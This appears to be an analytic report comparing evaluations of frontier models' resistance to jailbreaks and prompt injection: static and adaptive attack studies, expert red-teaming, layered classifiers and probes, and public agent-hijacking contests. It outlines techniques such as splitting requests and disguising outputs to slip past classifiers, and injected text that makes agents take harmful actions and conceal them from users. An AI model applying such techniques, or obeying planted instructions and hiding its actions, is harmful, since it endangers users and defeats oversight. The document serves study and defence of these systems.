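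It is unknown how often the judge misses real jailbreaks of the two strongest models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 replies from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after review none of these was a real jailbreak, so they could not be used to measure the judge's miss rate.

The judge also did not test whether the dangerous information was correct, so FAR.AI's figures can't show how much an answer would help someone.

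A more serious limit is that the team excluded all adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model being tested, because running such a search for so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adaptive attacks also broke most of the 12 defences. The broad static test was enough to find serious problems in Grok and Gemini, but the good results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show how well they would resist a persistent attacker. Testing that requires other measures, such as the hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak.

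The July ranking also predates several newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside testing it organised. That may well be true, but newer versions are not always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

### Adaptive attacks on three Claude models

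The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested Claude models with the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out. The first version of its study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), appeared in June and covered two models. The later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), added Fable 5.1 and a stricter panel of judges. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks.

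| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which adapts to replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated refinement, which adapts to replies | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Tree search was 50 times as successful against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as successful against Fable 5. Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a static test made only of such disguises.

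Tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, in large part because Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Declining to answer is a good defence against harmful output, but the figures suggest that Fable 5 improved by stopping more conversations early rather than by handling the rest better.

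Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, particularly against persuasive rewording. Franco treats this as a sign that robustness does not always improve from one version to the next. But AI4I had also switched to a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the rise from 0.4% to 7.6% could come from a weaker target, a better attacker or both. AI4I could find out by running the newer attacker against Fable 5.

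The success rates in this study also depended heavily on how successes were judged. During the attacks, an automated scorer flagged apparent successes, which a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed. A success counted only if at least four of the five agreed. For repeated refinement against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged successes. Without the panel, the reported success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

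Using a panel of judges also has problems. The June version used three judges and a majority vote, but one judge confirmed 99–100% of the flagged replies, so a reply needed only one of the other two votes to be confirmed. In the new panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% of the reviewed replies harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58% and 67% harmful. Because the judges differed this much, the absolute rates are uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the same panel judged all three models.

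Franco's conclusion that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" is too strong for these results. Each adaptive method failed on more than 90% of the requests, so someone who wanted one particular answer would usually not have got it. The successes also included insults, copyright infringement and poor financial advice, which are much less dangerous than help with a weapon. But success rates were above average in some categories. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests and 18.6% of those involving child safety.

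FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while AI4I confirmed 620 harmful replies from the same model. These results are compatible because AI4I let its attacker write a new attack for each request and counted every success, whereas FAR.AI looked for one fixed method that would work on most requests in a dangerous domain. A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it without further searching, but a model can lack one and still give harmful replies to individual requests.

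### Many successes from one weakness

Developers use automated attacks to improve their models as well as to test them. They collect the attacks that worked and train the model to resist them. He and colleagues found that the method that finds the most successful attacks is not always the best choice for this training.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) compares RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections. By the usual measure, PISmith is stronger. The paper cites an earlier test against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano in which PISmith succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and RL-Hammer 86%. In the paper's own test, both methods were run on 560 pairs of user tasks and planted tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

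The team then trained two small models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, in which the model copies examples of good behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks the models had not seen. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack, so lower numbers mean a better defence.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
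|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four cases. With 40 tasks, though, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The results differ by eight tasks in the first row but by only one or two in the others, and differences that small could easily be chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks make better training data, but it does not establish that PISmith's attacks make worse training data.

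He and colleagues suspected that both methods had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because an attack that works earns the same reward whether or not it is new. Both methods include some pressure towards variety, but it acts on the wording, so a model can satisfy it by rewording the same trick.

To test this idea, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. They then measured how well those strategies explained a separate group of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that kept finding new strategies should have scored higher as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen and 0.35 against Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the early stages, even as PISmith added more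 successful attacks.

The researchers built a method, PIPETTE, which rewards an attack more if the known strategies do not explain it. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Training on its attacks gave the best defence in all four cases, with attacks succeeding between 2.5% and 20% of the time. This supports their explanation, but PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either rival method against both models, so variety may not be the only cause. The researchers also used a language model to classify which strategies were the same, and its classifications could be wrong.

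The expert's attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but many of these probably exploit the same few weaknesses because the expert relied on a small set of effective techniques. Timm and colleagues account for this overlap in their estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success, by measuring how many techniques the working attacks share, but they don't correct their count of universal jailbreaks for it. The count shows how easily someone could find a way past Grok's safeguards, but not how many separate flaws the developer would have to fix.

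## Expert testing of safeguards against dangerous requests

FAR.AI's search relied on known techniques and did not adapt to the models it tested. Companies and governments also have experts attack the safeguards for hours or weeks to learn what a skilled and persistent attacker could do. These tests focus on requests where a good answer could help someone cause mass harm, mainly through biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. These are also the subjects that companies protect most heavily.

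### The layers around a model

Refusal training applies to every subject and adds nothing to the cost of running the model. It stops most plain requests, but Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that it fails on requests in forms the training did not include. Companies therefore also use classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of their strongest models.

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It catches openly dangerous requests and many that are disguised in familiar ways. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through even if the request looked harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past both classifiers in Anthropic's tests. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model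 then puts back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could recognise it as harmful without seeing the request. To counter these attacks, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer and the request together.

Disguises of this kind also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, it scored 49% and 32.3%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a poor answer. But the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

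A linear probe checks the model's internal signals, scoring harmfulness as a weighted sum of the numbers that the model's layers produce for each token. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open Google model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack conversations, nearly matching a classifier that uses much more computation, but it flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

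Other safeguards focus on the user rather than the message. Finding a universal jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and each one that triggers a classifier gives the company a chance to notice and ban the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attacks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. These measures do little against someone who already has a working jailbreak, and they may take effect only after the model has given a harmful answer.

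Companies can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that want Mythos have to apply for access. This protects the public version without denying the model to professionals, but it depends on how well applicants are vetted.

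A company can repair its safeguards after an attack succeeds. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, and its success against this technique is little evidence that it would stop a different one.

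### Why the UK institute counts hours

The UK AI Security Institute attacks these layers in cooperation with the companies, reports the weaknesses it finds and helps fix them. Its work on OpenAI's biology safeguards began in May 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to any single launch.

UK AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, because a person planning serious harm would need many useful answers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 the team had found one in every system it had tested. Because the team succeeded against all of them, it compares their protection by recording how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

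The report compares two leading systems released six months apart and tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public technique to the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

The time a single search takes is a noisy measure of how hard a system is to break, because an expert may hit on the right idea early or late. If two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert were equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the true ratio could be far from 42. The exact ratio is weaker evidence of progress than the fact that a public technique worked on one system while the other needed a new jailbreak.

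In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the red team, describes the same results and calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on the expert's skill and tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts, so an hour of expert time can include a great deal of machine work. Time to discovery is also a poor predictor of how long the next person will need, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in minutes until the company blocks it.

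The time experts need to break a model's safeguards does not measure how dangerous the model is. UK AISI says that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, but its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a dangerous request does not show whether a novice could use the information.

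### Gaps between companies, topics and kinds of access

The improvement did not extend to every system. Davies reports that some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. By the same calculation, luck alone would produce a tenfold gap like this about 9% of the time for any one pair. But the institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

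The gap between topics was larger. Testers needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies often build a classifier for one subject and rely on refusal training for the rest. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Even within a protected subject, the institute found some malicious requests that the model answered without any jailbreak.

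Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Services that offer a closed model without some of its classifiers may create similar weaknesses.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Davies recalls that some people expected smarter models to recognise malicious requests and become hard to jailbreak, even if developers made no special effort to protect them. To test this, the institute plotted models' scores on GPQA against their resistance to attacks and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.097).

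R² measures how well a straight line through the points predicts one quantity from the other:

R² = 1 − (squared errors from the line) / (squared differences from the average).

R² runs from 0, where the line predicts no better than the average, to 1, where every point lies on the line. Here it was 0.097, so knowing a model's capability reduces the squared error in predicting its robustness by 9.7%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, the square root of 0.097. More capable models were a little more robust, as Davies acknowledges, but the trend was weak.

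The number is imprecise because each model supplies only one data point. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.66. The attacks came from a public competition, run by the institute and the company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make agents carry out many kinds of malicious request, so the result may not apply to experts who spend hours attacking biology safeguards. Companies also spend different amounts on safeguards, which could hide an effect of model capability.

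The institute attributes robustness mainly to effort and investment. The gap between topics supports this better than R² does. The same model took five hours to break on biology but 10 minutes elsewhere, so its general capability cannot explain the difference.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one such safeguard with unusual openness. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. Claude uses it to generate thousands of example conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples. To cover a new kind of attack, the company can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

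Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first trial in which 183 outside participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with a single jailbreak. But the prototype safeguard refused so many harmless requests, and used so much computing power, that it was not practical to deploy.

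In an automated test of a lighter version of the classifiers, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts worked on the unprotected model and 4.4% on the protected one. The classifiers required 23.7% more compute and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week and try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end four people had got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

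The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally respond to attacks it sees.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, using paid outside testers and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it drew them to all eight.

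| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

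The clearest result is the reduction in computing. In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4. The post also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the newer version of the old design, in the table's first row, had already reached 0.073%, so the change of design accounts for only a small part of that drop.

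The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would have been almost 50%. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over the course of testing.

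The final design withstood about 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. However, that vulnerability would probably count as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's threshold, which required success on only 75% of requests, or six questions out of eight.

Totals like 1,736 hours also don't measure how long one expert needs, because they include the time of everyone who tried and failed. The four universal jailbreaks of the first design took an average of 27 hours each to find, by their discoverers' estimates. The testers found none in the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

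### Safeguards on the models of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. SC Media reports that participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none, while other outside testers found a handful. Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

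The public bounty alone is weak support for that. The 2025 demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5 would find none about three-quarters of the time. The case for Fable 5 rests more on the thousands of hours of testing before launch by the US government, the UK institute, other testers and Anthropic's own staff. However, Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the institute had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

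Part of this strength comes from blocking many harmless requests. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent but resemble dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier test, but it suggests that harmless requests are now blocked much more often.

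The safeguards affected biology users most, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these blocks by about 85% in August. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5.

Testers and companies can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4 (critical), for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is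 to use and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration as in the Amazon report, so that finding would score low on the first factor.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This does not necessarily mean that no universal jailbreak was found, because a method that worked on many tasks could fall short of critical if it was hard to use and its discoverer kept it secret.

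The system card also says that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. AI4I had found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but it had also changed the model it used to attack. Anthropic's result makes it more likely that Fable 5.1 itself resists harmful requests less well than Fable 5.

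OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the refusals fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI also retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A developer's own tests are useful for catching old weaknesses, but the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on attacks that the defences' designers chose.

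### Why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute had found one in every system it tested. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the institute's date from December 2025, before Fable 5 existed. The two searches also differed greatly.

FAR.AI tried only fixed attacks, whereas an expert at the institute can spend a whole day on one system, learn from each refusal and invent something new. A search like FAR.AI's is good at finding public techniques like the one that broke the first system in the institute's biology tests. Breaking the second system required a new jailbreak, which such a search could have found only if the jailbreak combined techniques already on its list. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably resemble the second system.

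FAR.AI's broader scope makes its result more encouraging. The institute's seven-hour figure concerns biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, whereas FAR.AI would have counted success in any of five domains. It failed in all five, which suggests that the two companies had extended strong protection beyond biology, although its judge probably missed some successes. Even so, protection against known techniques may delay an expert by only hours. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's team had recently got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

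## Public competitions to hijack AI agents

A few experts can spend days on one system, but they can't cover dozens of models or think of everything thousands of people might try. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which anyone can attack AI systems for prize money. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the main reason for such contests, which is that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adjust them to each target. Crowds can also find weaknesses that automated search misses, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' smaller contest.

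The attacks are also cheap to collect. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, which is less than $3 in prize money per attack.

### Setting the task and the test of success

The same action can be right in one task and harmful in another, so the organisers have to define a hijack separately for each scenario. They specify the user's request, which text the attacker controls, and what the agent must do for the attack to succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

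A participant writes the planted text, sees how the agent responds and tries again. The tools are simulated, so no real inbox is at risk. Gray Swan hides the models' names so that a company's reputation doesn't influence which model people attack.

### The 2025 challenge

The first large contest of this kind ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants tried to make agents leak private data, drop their safety rules, produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions. An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

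Participants could attack directly, as the agent's user, or through indirect prompt injection. The indirect attacks were far more successful.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked private data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap appears in all three categories that allow a comparison, so it does not come from people using indirect attacks mainly for easier kinds of goals. A plausible reason is that safety training teaches models to be wary mostly of what users ask for, and much less of what documents contain. But participants chose their own methods and scenarios, so the two columns do not compare the same people attacking the same tasks.

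The percentages are also hard to compare with those from other contests. The reported success rate across all categories and both methods is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The higher figure must use a smaller denominator, perhaps only the attempts that people submitted for judging. On Gray Swan's results page, which divides successes by all chats, the highest failure rate for any model was 6.49%.

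The researchers then selected 4,700 of the attacks to make a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) and ran them against 19 models. A single attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so the attacks also worked on models they had not been developed against.

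### Hijacks that the user does not notice

A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dropped direct attacks and used a stricter test of success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as shopping or medical systems, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen.

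In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because people usually read only an agent's final reply. Many products also offer a log of the agent's actions, but it can be too long to check. Software tested whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply on criteria such as showing no sign of the planted instructions. Seven scenarios used only the software check, so an attack could succeed even if the agent didn't hide it.

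Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The link between capability and robustness was again weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

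These rates are lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action, because an attack counted only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the check on its reply in about 53% of those, which gives its reported rate of 8.5%. Only 23.7% of the harmful actions by Claude Opus 4.5 passed the reply check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate.

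Which figure better measures risk depends on whether the harm can be undone. A user who learns at once that the agent has marked an email as read can reverse it. If the agent has sent private files to a stranger, telling the user afterwards doesn't get them back, so the higher figure is the better measure.

Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.82%), followed by computer-using agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. The scenarios could also have been harder. The team gives narrow error margins for these rates, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for tool use, but these are right only if the attempts are independent. Many attempts came from the same people reusing the same ideas, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

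### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, the team selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

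This limits the risk that someone will develop an attack on a freely available model and then use it on a closed one. Attacks that worked on Qwen seem to have almost never worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Companies with weaker models have more reason to worry, because an attack developed against the strongest model will probably work on theirs too.

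Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on robust models transfer well because they exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but there are simpler explanations for some of the pattern. Participants could develop an attack on a weak model and then try it on a stronger one, so any attack that succeeded on the stronger model would already work on both. The people who beat Opus 4.5 were probably also among the most skilled, so their attacks might have been better.

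Some attacks needed only small changes to work in new situations. The team looked for groups of nearly identical attacks and found five. One group of 63 attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 presented the situation as a simulation controlled by the planted text. One participant wrote all of them, and three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

An attack that had worked once did not always work again, even against the same model, because models choose their words partly at random. For the Claude and GPT models, repeating a successful attack worked at least half the time. A success rate of 0.5% means that people searching for an attack needed about 200 attempts for each success. Someone who has already found a working attack can expect to succeed much more often, as long as the next victim's situation is similar enough.

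### What fifteen attempts add

The selected attacks became a benchmark that developers now use to report how well new models resist prompt injection. The benchmark leaves out the attacks that never worked, so its scores are not comparable with the contest's rates. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 0.5% of attempts in the contest and 2.5% of the selected attacks. The same model failed 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as very strong.

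Developers often report the share of attacks that succeed within several attempts, since a real attacker can send more than one email. Anthropic published such figures in July 2026 when it released Claude Opus 5. According to Schneier on Security, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% against the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic was 16.5%.

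If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed 1 − 0.969^15 of the time, or about 38%, nearly twice the reported 20.0%. The table makes the same comparison for other models. The two rows for Opus 4.5 come from the earlier benchmark.

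| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The reported figure is lower in every case because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt works 14% of the time in 22 of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 78. The average success rate for one attempt is then 22% × 14%, or 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in about 90% of the 22 vulnerable scenarios, or about 20 of the 100. These invented numbers reproduce both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Difficulty surely varies more smoothly across the real scenarios, but any such variation concentrates failures in the harder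 ones and lowers the result below the figure calculated by assuming that attempts are independent.

Because of clustering, an agent that resists in most situations may keep resisting in them, however often someone tries the known attacks. In the invented example, the chance of a successful attack would never exceed 22%, even with unlimited attempts, whereas if attempts were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one in 100 succeeded. But for a user in one of the vulnerable situations, the average greatly understates the risk.

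The Arena contest shows the same clustering. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of working, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the difference arose because participants did not spread their attempts evenly and had good reason to repeat an attack that worked.

More attempts can still help an attacker a great deal if it learns from each one. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade, partly on techniques from its contests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, the company's open-weight model, in which Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single prompt injections rarely worked, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. In Reflection AI's own test, which used one fixed message, attacks on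 Beam succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

### Generous conditions and uneven effort

Participants in the Arena contest knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which tool call would count as a success. Someone who sends a malicious email usually has to guess what the recipient's agent is doing and which tools it has.

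Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks because the conditions favored attackers, but the rates could still understate that vulnerability. The participants included beginners, whose failures lower the average, and a skilled attacker with more time might succeed more often. The contest also gave attackers only one turn, whereas a real attacker might plant instructions in several places or influence an agent over many steps.

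The settings could also have made models look more vulnerable than they are in use. The team turned off most models' extended reasoning to compare them with models that lack it. When the team tested Kimi K2 both ways on the selected attacks, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it. In the 2025 contest, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and extending it made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

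Participants made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5, but similar numbers of people, usually 130 to 160, attacked each model. The order of the models also stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Large differences, such as that between 0.5% and 8.5%, are therefore probably real and not a result of uneven effort. Smaller ones might depend on which models a few strong participants concentrated on.

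OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants already had weeks of practice and a stock of working attacks. The researchers warn that the late entry may have made o3 look less secure.

### Developers as sponsors and subjects

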